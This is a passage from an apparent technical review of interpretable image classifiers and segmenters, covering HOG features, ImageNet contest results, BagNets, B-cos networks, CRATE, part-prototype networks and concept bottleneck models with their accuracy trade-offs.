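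1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and the upper from the lower. If the differences are 40 and 30, the brightness changes with a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 at an angle of about 37 degrees.
2. Divide the image into cells of, say, 8 by 8 pixels. For each cell, make a histogram with nine bins of 20 degrees each. The pixel above adds 50 to the bin for 20 to 40 degrees.
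3. Take each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring cells and divide its 36 numbers by their overall size. If a brighter lamp doubles every difference, the division cancels the doubling.
4. List the numbers from all blocks. A window of 64 by 128 pixels has 7 × 15 overlapping blocks, which makes 3,780 numbers.
5. Multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. If the total is high enough, report an object.

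To search a whole photograph, the program moves the window across it, then shrinks the photograph and repeats the search to find larger objects, so it uses the same weights at every position and size. Within the window, an edge can shift by a few pixels without leaving its cell, so small movements change the features very little.

A person can understand each of these steps on its own, but the whole calculation is far too long for anyone to follow. The first four steps are fixed arithmetic, and each number they produce has a plain description, such as the amount of near-vertical edge in one small square relative to its surroundings. The weights in the last step are learned, but one can draw them as a picture of the edges that count for or against a pedestrian.

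Researchers often could not explain why such a detector failed, even though they knew every formula in it. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) begin with a detector that used HOG and a linear SVM and mistook a patch of sea water for a car. They considered the features too numerous for people to inspect directly, and built a method that turns a set of features back into images that would produce them. The reconstructed sea water looked like a car. Other confident false alarms also looked like the object the detector had reported when reconstructed, although the original photographs plainly showed something else.

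Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not fix such errors, because the histograms had discarded the information that separated water from cars. They needed what amounts to a post-hoc explanation to discover this loss, even though a hand-written formula produced the histograms.

Adding more kinds of features improves accuracy, within limits. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025) combined HOG with measures of texture, disorder and similarity between neighbouring rows and columns, giving 780 features for each 784-pixel Fashion-MNIST picture. It reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for a linear SVM on raw pixels. Most of that gain came from the classifier, an SVM with a curved decision boundary, which already reaches 89.7% on raw pixels. The features are individually interpretable, as the paper claims, but this SVM scores a new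 picture by its similarity to many stored training examples, which is harder to read than a weighted sum.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The decisive comparison between hand-designed and learned features came from an annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per test image, and its answer counted as wrong if all five missed the correct category.

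In 2012, the University of Toronto's SuperVision team (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton) entered the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network later known as AlexNet. In ImageNet's published results, its error was 16.4% using only the supplied training data and 15.3% with additional images. The best entry with hand-designed features, from the University of Tokyo's ISI team, had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained on two graphics processors for about a week.

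*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, calls 2012 a turning point. The vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep convolutional networks, and almost all were in 2014. Hand-designed features lasted a little longer in the separate task of finding every object in an image, where the 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors but used a convolutional network to rescore the results. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts a trained person's error on the classification task at about 5%, which the winning network beat in 2015.

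| Year | Entry | Features | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | Hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | Hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI (second) | Hand-designed | 26.2% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (winner) | Learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | Learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | Learned | 3.6% |
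| 2017 | SENet (winner) | Learned | 2.3% |

The entries that lost by 10 points in 2012 were not readable either, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. Most of them used Fisher vectors, which record how small descriptors of colour or edge direction, taken all over the image, depart from a set of typical patterns. The University of Oxford's team used 1,024 typical patterns, got 135,000 numbers for each of two descriptor types, and passed these to linear classifiers.

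Larger feature vectors also gave lower error rates. A team from Xerox's European research centre and the French institute INRIA had an error of 33.4% with 64,000 numbers per image and 27.1% with about a million. Another entry involving Xerox had an error of 36.2% using a very simple rule, which chose the category whose average image was nearest. Even that rule relied on a learned distance between vectors of 64,000 numbers.

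So the contest measured the advantage of learned features over hand-designed ones in models that were all too large for a person to follow. It included nothing like a short rule list, which would presumably have done far worse.

### Where the unreadable part goes

A designer who wants a readable image classifier can therefore keep the raw pixels as inputs or give a simple classifier richer features, and both options have serious drawbacks. With raw pixels, a person can check every input value, but a small model is inaccurate, and a more accurate one grows until nobody can read it, as the soft trees did. Richer features improve accuracy, but the difficult part of the recognition then takes place in the features, so a person would need to understand those. AlexNet ended in a weighted sum for each of the 1,000 categories, much like the linear classifiers it beat, and its advantage came from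 the layers before that sum.

Decision trees also struggle outside vision when their inputs are too raw. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) trained models to classify fifth-degree polynomials by their roots. Given only the coefficients, neural networks reached 84.3% and decision trees 59.9%, averaged over the classes. When the inputs were instead 63 mathematical features, a decision tree could closely imitate a trained network. Such features were available because mathematicians already knew which properties of a polynomial might matter and could define each one exactly.

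Nobody has found a similar list for photographs of everyday objects. Even a short rule about handles and rims would need a program that can find them in the pixels.

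## Networks that must show the image evidence they use

Nobody can list all the visual features that matter, so designers of interpretable networks usually let the network learn them and restrict how it can use them. The restriction exposes part of the evidence, such as which image patch raised the score for "car" and by how much. The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points, depending on the restriction and the ordinary network chosen for comparison.

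### Votes from small patches

One option is to keep the receptive field small. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, and replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters. A one-by-one filter combines only the features at a single position, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Each final feature in the resulting networks, called BagNets, depends on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, taken from a 224-by-224 image.

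A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The score for the image is the average over all patches. The patch scores for a category therefore form a heat map that averages exactly to the network's score for that category, which a post-hoc heat map cannot guarantee. The average ignores where the patches are, so, as Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

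The patch scores are useful for finding faults. The strongest evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The network classified one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the highest-scoring patches showed the curved green edges of some cucumber. But nobody can read how the network turned those edges into a score for "apple", since that happens in the many layers applied to each patch. Brendel and Bethge state explicitly that they use "interpretability" to mean only the way the network combines evidence from patches.

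Given five guesses per image, BagNets reach 87.6% accuracy with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. *Optimizing LaneSegNet for Real-Time Lane Topology Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports a five-guess error of 7.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, or 93.0% accuracy, so restricting the network to these patches lowers accuracy by about 5 and 12 points, respectively. BagNets also processed only about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the feature grid less from layer to layer.

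BagNets lose only a modest amount of accuracy by ignoring the arrangement of an object's parts, partly because ordinary networks also rely heavily on local texture. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept the textures but destroyed the shapes, the top-five accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. ImageNet is therefore probably a lenient test for BagNets. A robot that has to work out which of two boxes lies on top needs the arrangement, which is lost when a network averages over patches. The approach suits tasks that depend on small details, and *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) applies it to checking whether two photographs show the same person.

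### Weights that line up with the image

B-cos networks leave the receptive field alone and change the multiplication step. If the weights of an ordinary unit have length one, its weighted sum of the inputs x equals ‖x‖ cos θ, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and θ is the angle between input and weights. A B-cos unit computes

output = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ),

usually with B = 2. If the weights point in the same direction as the input, both kinds of unit output ‖x‖. At an angle of 60 degrees, the ordinary unit outputs 0.5‖x‖ and the B-cos unit 0.25‖x‖. At 80 degrees, the values are 0.17‖x‖ and 0.03‖x‖. A B-cos unit can thus respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, and training pushes the weights towards patterns that distinguish the classes. The design also removes biases, the constants that ordinary layers add to their sums, because a constant does not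 come from any part of the image.

For any one image, the whole network then equals a single linear map, which makes its heat maps exact. Böhle and colleagues tested the heat maps by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. A B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90%, about 63 points higher than a popular post-hoc method applied to the ordinary ResNet-50.

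An exact map of the evidence a network uses can still be unhelpful. Some B-cos networks learned to take positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image, which made up for the constant terms these networks lack, and then used the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. Their maps correctly showed bright borders but gave users little useful information. Böhle and colleagues had to change the training targets to stop this.

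The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that ordinary and B-cos networks label correctly with one guess. The last column comes from *B-cosification* (2024), in which Arya, Rao and colleagues converted trained ordinary networks into B-cos networks and then trained them further.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
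| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | – |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Same, with convolutional first layers | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

With standard training, the B-cos convolutional networks lose at most two points, and the large B-cos transformers lose less than one. Their lack of biases seems to explain much of this loss. When Böhle and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks without biases, the B-cos versions did about as well or better. The tiny transformer loses ten points, perhaps because a small network has less spare capacity.

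The converted networks beat their ordinary originals in five of the twelve cases that Arya and colleagues tried, but they also received up to 90 extra passes through the training images that the originals did not, so this doesn't show that B-cos improves accuracy. The strongest ordinary networks have so far lost the most accuracy. ResNet-50 with the longer training drops from 80.9% to 77.3% when converted, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern design, loses 5 points when built as a B-cos network. Böhle and colleagues reply that other researchers had carefully tuned that training procedure for ConvNeXt. They expect similar effort to help B-cos, and they may be right.

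The exponent B also controls the trade-off. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, raising it from 1.25 to 2.5 made the maps much clearer and reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

A B-cos map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inserting a sparse autoencoder, a layer that rewrites the features as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The rest of the network receives only this rewritten version, so the contributions of the entries add up exactly to the class score. In one example, an entry that responds to yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". When the network labelled a basketball photograph as volleyball, much of the score for each sport came from entries for balls, jerseys and limbs, which the two sports share. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than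 3 points relative to a B-cos network, in addition to the losses in the table. A person or another program must also name the entries.

### Layers with a stated purpose

CRATE, a "white-box" transformer, offers a different kind of readability. Its designers began with a formula for what good features should be like and derived each layer as one approximate step towards it. If Z stands for the features of all the patches in an image, the network tries to make

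R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₁

as large as possible. R(Z) estimates how many bits it takes to encode all the features together, so it is large when they are varied. Rᶜ(Z) estimates how many bits they take when encoded with a few learned groups of directions, so it is small when the features fit those groups closely. ‖Z‖₁ adds up the absolute values and is small when most features are zero, and λ sets how much that counts. In each layer, an attention step, which mixes information between patches, reduces Rᶜ, and a second step makes the features sparser.

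An engineer can measure whether each layer does what the formula requires, as *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) does. Ordinary transformers can't be checked this way because their layers have no stated objective. But the learned directions have no names, and knowing that layer 7 compresses its features does not explain why the model classified a patch as a mug. The same paper relies on post-hoc analysis to argue that the features have a clear meaning. Although CRATE is called a white-box model, it is far from meeting the definition used for fully transparent pipelines.

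The derivation originally lowered accuracy considerably. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports ImageNet accuracy of 70.8% for the base-sized CRATE and 84.0% for the corresponding ordinary vision transformer. The two scores come from separate earlier papers, so differences in training may account for some of the 13-point gap. Yang and colleagues suspected that the sparsifying step was limiting accuracy, since the matching part of an ordinary transformer has eight times as many parameters. Enlarging the step's dictionary added 5.3 points in their own training set-up. A separate dictionary for the step's output added another 2.0, and a shortcut connection brought the total gain to about 8.

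The improved base model, CRATE-α, scores 83.2%, 0.8 points below the ordinary transformer's 84.0%, but it needs smaller image patches, and therefore more computation, to reach that score. The large version reaches 85.1%. Most of the gap has closed, but the changes also made CRATE more like an ordinary transformer. With separate dictionaries for encoding and output, the step no longer follows directly from the formula, although Yang and colleagues maintain that the model remains mathematically interpretable.

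### How a part-prototype network reaches an answer

Part prototypes are closer to how a person might justify a label, by pointing to a similar example. Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and others introduced them for image classification in 2019 with the network ProtoPNet. *ProtoSeg* (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to labelling every pixel, which is closer to what a robot needs.

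For each feature vector z in the backbone's output grid, the network measures the squared distance d² to every stored prototype p, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The similarity is large when the two vectors nearly coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. A linear layer then takes a weighted sum of the similarities to score each class. Each prototype belongs to one class, and its weight starts at 1 for that class and −0.5 for the others. These weights stay fixed for most of training.

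Suppose a network has two classes, car and road, with two prototypes each, and ε is 0.0001. For one position in a street photograph, it might compute the following values.

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Added to car | Added to road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: wheel | 0.05 | 3.04 | +3.04 | −1.52 |
| Car: roof | 4 | 0.22 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Road: asphalt | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | +0.69 |
| Road: painted line | 9 | 0.11 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
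| Total | | | 2.86 | −0.83 |

Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives "car" a probability of about 98%. A person can see that the wheel prototype determined this result and can look up the training photograph it came from. ProtoSeg repeats the calculation at every position in the grid, then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the input photograph.

A step called projection makes that lookup possible. During training, the prototypes are free vectors that need not match anything in a real image. Developers later replace each one with the nearest feature vector from a training image, so that it stands for a patch someone can view. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 21 classes, ProtoSeg's mIoU rose from 68.2 after the main training to 72.0 after projection. Discarding a third of the prototypes afterwards did not change the score.

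Prototypes of the same class tend to converge on the same part of an object, which wastes most of them. Sacha and colleagues added a training penalty for this overlap. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from a car's viewpoint, the penalty made the explanation more informative by reducing the overlap between prototypes from 58% to 24%, and it also raised the network's accuracy from 61.6 to 67.2 mIoU.

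### Labelling street scenes with prototypes

ProtoSeg and its successor, ScaleProtoSeg, both build on DeepLabv2, a black-box segmentation network with a 101-layer ResNet backbone. In *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation*, Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2024) compared all three on Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, which has 150 indoor and outdoor classes, and later tried the even larger COCO-Stuff. The table shows mIoU in per cent.

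| Images | DeepLabv2 | ProtoSeg | ScaleProtoSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, test | 70.4 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| Pascal VOC, test | 79.7 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| ADE20K, validation | 34.0 | 29.7 | 34.2 |
| COCO-Stuff, validation | 39.7 | 33.0 | 34.5 |

On street scenes, using prototypes lowers the score by 3.4 points in ProtoSeg and 1.9 in ScaleProtoSeg. On Pascal, both lose about seven. The introduction to the ProtoSeg paper reports no significant decrease in performance, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers, and the results section does report one. In the paper's example images, some of the loss occurs in fine detail, where ProtoSeg can be inaccurate even though it captures the overall outline of objects. Such errors would matter to a gripper reaching for an edge.

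The Cityscapes comparison is also uneven because the two models had different pretraining. DeepLabv2's backbone was pretrained on COCO, a segmentation dataset, whereas the best ProtoSeg used a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. When ProtoSeg also starts from COCO, it scores only 56.8 on the Cityscapes test set, nearly 14 points below DeepLabv2, and its deficit on Pascal grows from 7 points to 11. Sacha and colleagues suggest that segmentation training makes features concentrate on object borders, which make poor prototypes. Developers can choose the better starting point, so the 67.0 ProtoSeg scores with the ImageNet start is a fair measure of what it can do. But nobody has reported results for DeepLabv2 with that start in the same experiments, so it remains uncertain how much the prototypes alone lower the score. Sacha and colleagues also left out a final clean-up step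 that they say could raise ProtoSeg's score.

ScaleProtoSeg's narrow win on ADE20K needs similar caution. Porta and colleagues took DeepLabv2's score of 34.0 from another paper rather than rerunning the network in their own set-up. ScaleProtoSeg's score also varied by about 0.2 between runs, which is as large as its lead. The result is therefore good evidence that any loss of accuracy on ADE20K is small, but it is no evidence that prototypes improve accuracy. On COCO-Stuff, where Porta and colleagues tried to match the baseline's set-up, ScaleProtoSeg scored 5 points below the baseline.

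### Prototypes at several scales

A nearby car may fill a third of a street photograph, while one at the end of the road covers a few dozen pixels. DeepLabv2 handles this range of sizes by computing four sets of features in parallel, each taking in a different amount of the surroundings, and adding them together. ProtoSeg compares its prototypes with the sum, so a prototype for a wheel, for example, must also match whatever context the four sets contributed.

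ScaleProtoSeg keeps the four sets separate and gives each class twelve prototypes, three per set. A prototype can then represent a small detail or a large part with its surroundings. This fits measurements on Cityscapes and ADE20K, where prototypes at the finest scale respond to many small regions and those at the coarsest scale respond to fewer, larger ones. For cars, one finest-scale prototype matched the upper part of the vehicle and seemed to respond more to cars further away.

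ScaleProtoSeg is also more accurate than ProtoSeg on datasets where object size varies widely. It leads by about 1.5 points on Cityscapes and 4.5 on ADE20K, whose scenes contain objects at many distances. The two are level on Pascal, where object size varies less.

ScaleProtoSeg combines the twelve prototypes of each class into three groups to make its explanations easier to read. A group's score is a weighted geometric mean, which is high only if every prototype with real weight in the group matches well. With equal weights, similarities of 3 and 3 give 3, whereas 9 and 0.1 give √0.9, or about 0.95. An ordinary average of the second pair would be 4.55, so a single strong match could give the group a high score. Grouping lowers mIoU by 0.4 to 0.8 points but makes the explanation much shorter. In ProtoSeg, about 134 prototypes have a noticeable weight in the score of each Cityscapes class,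 because prototypes of other classes lower that score, compared with 13 in ScaleProtoSeg.

### The cost of an older backbone

DeepLabv2, the network ScaleProtoSeg is built on, dates from 2017 at the latest, and black-box segmentation has improved a lot since. SegFormer, a transformer that Enze Xie and colleagues published in 2021, scored 84.0 on the Cityscapes validation images, compared with 71.4 for DeepLabv2 and 69.0 for ScaleProtoSeg. ScaleProtoSeg is therefore 15 points behind SegFormer, but only 2.4 points behind DeepLabv2, and the other 12.6 points come from using an old network.

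The gap is wider on ADE20K. InternImage, a very large convolutional network that Wenhai Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, scored 62.9 there. That is nearly 29 points more than ScaleProtoSeg, even though ScaleProtoSeg matches its own baseline. Both of these black-box results are several years old, so the gap to the best models of 2026 is at least as large.

It is not known whether prototypes would still lower performance by only two or three points on a modern backbone. The loss may be larger, since B-cos networks lost more on the stronger convolutional designs than on the standard ResNet-50. Transformers pose a further difficulty because each of their features may depend on the whole image, so a prototype taken from one grid position may describe much more than the patch shown to the user.

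Researchers have begun to make newer backbones interpretable, at least for classification. Arya and colleagues converted CLIP, a widely used network trained to match images with text, into an interpretable network that came closer to CLIP's original accuracy than an earlier method had. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts visual foundation models, large networks pretrained for general use, to interpretable image classification. For a team choosing a perception system today, the old backbone accounts for most of the performance loss, and this will remain true until someone builds an interpretable segmentation network on a current backbone.

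### Whether people find the evidence meaningful

A prototype is useful only if a person agrees that the two patches are alike and can tell in what respect. In a 2019 footnote, Brendel and Bethge doubted that people would always see the likeness, because the network measures distance between feature vectors, and two images with similar vectors need not share anything a person would recognise. The later experiment in which faint noise made a bird's head match a stomach confirmed their doubt.

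In *HIVE* (2022), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked almost 1,000 people to evaluate explanations from BagNets, ProtoPNet, a tree of prototypes called ProtoTree, and one post-hoc heat map method. The explanations made people trust the networks' answers even when the answers were wrong, and did not help them enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This is a serious problem for a robot operator who has to decide whether to override a label, because the explanation can make the operator more confident in a wrong one.

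Prototypes for segmentation have had less scrutiny of this kind. Porta and colleagues argue that human studies are hard to scale to segmentation, so they use automatic measures instead. One, consistency, measures whether a prototype falls on the same labelled part, such as a wheel, from image to image. Another, stability, measures whether it stays on that part when the image changes slightly. ScaleProtoSeg scored 39 out of 100 for consistency on Pascal and 31 on Cityscapes, where the older ProtoSeg scored 34. ScaleProtoSeg's stability was 76 on Pascal but only 33 on Cityscapes. By these measures, many prototypes do not correspond to one recognisable part, and the problem is worse in the street scenes of Cityscapes.

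Designers have responded by making the features behind a prototype easier to trace. *This actually looks like that* (2024) combines prototypes with a BagNet backbone to diagnose disease from retinal scans. ProtoPNet's prototypes covered almost the entire retina in these scans, so a doctor learned nothing from seeing one. BagNet's small receptive fields made each prototype a small patch that contained all the evidence for the match. Accuracy was 98% and 97% in two evaluations, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 99% in both. *COMIX* (2025) uses a B-cos network as its backbone, so a user can trace each matched feature back to the pixels that produced it.

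Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drop part prototypes altogether, arguing that the feature extractor beneath them remains unreadable and that the explanations may be unfaithful. They asked 38 volunteers to rate, out of five, how easily they could find a meaning in FaCT's dictionary entries. The volunteers rated the entries far above the raw features of a B-cos network. Adding exact heat maps to the example images raised the ratings of entries from early layers by about half a point. The study did not include part prototypes. It recorded how interpretable the entries seemed to people but did not test whether people could use them to predict what the network would do, as Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability would require.

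## Networks that must predict through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, describe the evidence in words, whereas a matching image patch leaves the user to guess what the two patches have in common. The network first scores a list of named attributes, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the label from those scores. A person can compare the scores with the image and correct any that are wrong. Checking and correcting both depend on each score measuring the attribute it is named after, and tests published in 2026 suggest that the scores often measure something else.

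### From image to label

The backbone turns the image into features, as in other deep networks. A concept layer then turns the features into one score per concept, usually by taking a weighted sum and squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. A label layer calculates a score for each class from the concept scores alone. It often uses another weighted sum, which a person can follow, but how the network gets from pixels to concept scores remains opaque.

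Suppose a kitchen robot's network scores two concepts, "handle" and "metal", and its label layer uses the formulas

mug = handle − metal and saucepan = handle + metal − 1.

Because of glare on a saucepan, the network scores it 0.9 for "handle" but only 0.2 for "metal". The resulting class scores are 0.7 for "mug" and 0.1 for "saucepan", so the robot reports a mug. An operator checking the concept scores can spot the error and set "metal" to 1. The class scores change to −0.1 and 0.9, and the label becomes "saucepan". Researchers call this correction an intervention, and a heat map doesn't allow it because it gives the operator no comparable number to change.

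To train the network, developers need images with concept labels as well as class labels. In joint training, the concept layer learns from both the concept labels and errors in the final label. In sequential training, the concept layer learns from the concept labels only, and the label layer then learns from the concept scores. Some designs pass on the decimal scores (soft concepts), while others round them to 0 or 1 (hard concepts).

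### Incomplete concepts and leakage

Now add a plastic measuring jug and a china bowl to the robot's kitchen.

| Object | Handle | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 0 |
| Measuring jug | 1 | 0 |
| Saucepan | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl | 0 | 0 |

The mug and the jug have the same entries, so any classifier that receives only the true concepts must give both the same label. A large neural network would do no better than a weighted sum. If the four objects are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 75%, because half of the objects are mugs or jugs and the classifier gets half of those wrong. Adding a third concept, "printed scale", would separate the two in this kitchen, but a real kitchen may contain other lookalikes that require more concepts.

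A trained network can get past this limit without a new concept. The concept labels are 1 for the handles of mugs and jugs alike, but nothing stops the network from scoring mugs at about 0.97 and jugs at about 0.91. The label layer can then compute

mug score minus jug score = 100 × (handle − 0.94),

which gives +3 for a mug and −3 for a jug, or a probability of about 95% for the right one of the two. This is leakage, which Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, define as information about the image that the concept scores carry beyond their intended meaning.

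Leakage makes both the explanation and the correction unreliable. The operator sees "handle: 0.91" for a jug, which is accurate but doesn't explain why the network classified it as "jug" rather than "mug". If the operator sees the handle and correctly raises the score to 1, the formula gives +6, and the network now assigns a probability of 99.8% to the wrong answer, "mug".

Concept networks score well below black-box models on hard tasks, even with whatever leakage they contain. The standard test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In Galliamov and colleagues' comparison, a black-box network classified 91.9% of photographs correctly, while seven kinds of concept network scored between 64% and 76%. The gap was smaller on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, where the black box scored 89.3% and the concept networks 84% to 88%, perhaps because those animals are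 easier to tell apart by their attributes.

Galliamov and colleagues add a training penalty on how much information the concept scores retain about the image. They report that the penalty reduces leakage. It also raised the best concept network's score on CUB from 76% to 78%, which is still 14 points below the black box.

### How much the bird concepts can explain

A network that uses only named attributes can score 78%. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, asked how much of this accuracy the attributes could account for. They trained three kinds of classifier on the true concepts a human annotator had recorded for each image, without access to the image. The best, a small neural network, named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the concepts are informative, but widely used concept networks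 exceed 70%.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the middle of a rough band rather than a strict ceiling, because the annotations are imperfect. Only one paid online worker annotated each image, and some workers recorded the colour of a tail that the photograph doesn't show. The annotations are also yes-or-no answers, whereas a network may legitimately use differences of degree, such as how curved a beak is. The researchers don't take a higher score as proof of leakage, but they want to know where the extra accuracy comes from.

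The labels that researchers normally use for training are part of the explanation. Koh and colleagues reduced the original 312 attributes to 112 and replaced the individual annotations with a majority vote for each species. Every image of a species therefore has the same list of concepts, whatever the photograph shows. A bird with its legs hidden in the grass is still labeled as having black legs, and a female's labels omit any marking that most photographs of her species lack. These class-level labels agree with the individual annotations for only about 82% of the image–concept pairs. The figure was 84% when the annotators were certain, so careless guessing explains little of the mismatch.

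A network whose predictions exactly matched what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% for concept accuracy under the class-level labels. Published networks reach about 95%, so they must be predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. To do this, they must in effect recognise the species first. Since each species has a unique list of concepts, a network could get every concept right by identifying the bird and looking up its list. High concept accuracy can therefore be evidence that a network's explanation is not faithful.

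### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether the label layer depended on the concept scores shown to the user. They froze each trained network and fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the species from those scores alone. If the probe does much worse than the network's own label layer, the network is probably using information beyond the scores.

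The table gives species accuracy in per cent for a standard concept bottleneck and a concept embedding model. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a score and a list of numbers, and its label layer uses the lists.

| Network and training labels | Own label layer | Probe on concept scores | Probe on internal lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
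| Embedding model, per image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| Standard bottleneck, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | – |
| Standard bottleneck, per image | 58.2 | 57.2 | – |

The embedding model loses 7 or 15 points of accuracy when the probe gets only its concept scores, and recovers nearly all of it when the probe gets the internal lists. Users who inspect only the scores therefore miss part of the basis for the decision. The standard bottleneck has a much smaller gap, and some of it may come from differences in how the label layer and the probe were trained.

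The standard bottleneck's scores contain far more information about the species than the true concepts do. When the network is trained on class-level labels, rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes little of this extra information, and the probe's accuracy falls only from 69.0% to 68.5%. The rounded scores still identify the species because the network learned a separate list of concept values for each one from those labels.

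To find out how this information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built networks that differed in a few design choices. The receptive field had the largest effect. They replaced a ResNet-50 backbone with small-patch BagNets and trained the concept layer on class-level concept labels without species labels.

| Backbone | Patch width in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
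|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet | 33 | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet | 17 | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet | 9 | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet, joint training | 33 | 70.6 | 55.0 |

With patches 33 pixels wide, the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores drops from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy falls by only 5 points. Most of the lost species information must have come from beyond a local patch, such as the bird's overall shape or its surroundings. Concept accuracy falls further with nine-pixel patches, which are too small to show a wing pattern. Joint training raises species accuracy by 12 points but lowers concept accuracy by 20, because the species labels push the scores towards whatever separates the species.

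The length of the feature vector also matters. In a standard concept layer, a longer vector raises many concept scores at once, whether or not those concepts fit the image. When Saralajew and colleagues removed this effect from one small concept network, its concept accuracy barely changed (from 82.8% to 81.6%), but its species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The label layer had apparently relied heavily on the overall size of the scores.

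The 43% is close to the 37% that the true concepts support, but the first figure comes from class-level labels and the second from individual annotations. When the same restricted network learned from individual annotations, the probe reached only 25%. Saralajew and colleagues point out that changing the backbone alters more than the patch size, so we can't attribute all 29 lost points to the receptive field. Still, the effect is large and its direction is clear.

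### Birds' heads and hidden wings

A network limited to small patches can still use the wrong part of the bird. Each BagNet score comes from one known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check where that patch lay. With class-level labels, the highest-scoring patch for head concepts was near the head 80% of the time, but for body concepts it was near the body only 18% of the time. The network often predicted belly colour from the head, because the head is usually enough to identify the species and the species determines all the labels.

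Training on the individual annotations reduced this bias. The share rose to 46% for the body, fell to 59% for the head, and stayed below 10% for tails and legs. Better labels therefore help more than small patches alone, at least for large parts of the bird.

In another test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. If the score for "red wing" depends on the wing, it should drop when the wing is blurred. For the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so an operator watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change while the label changed.

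For the network with 33-pixel patches, the scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but this network clearly responds to missing evidence. But most of its response came from the head. Blurring it lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

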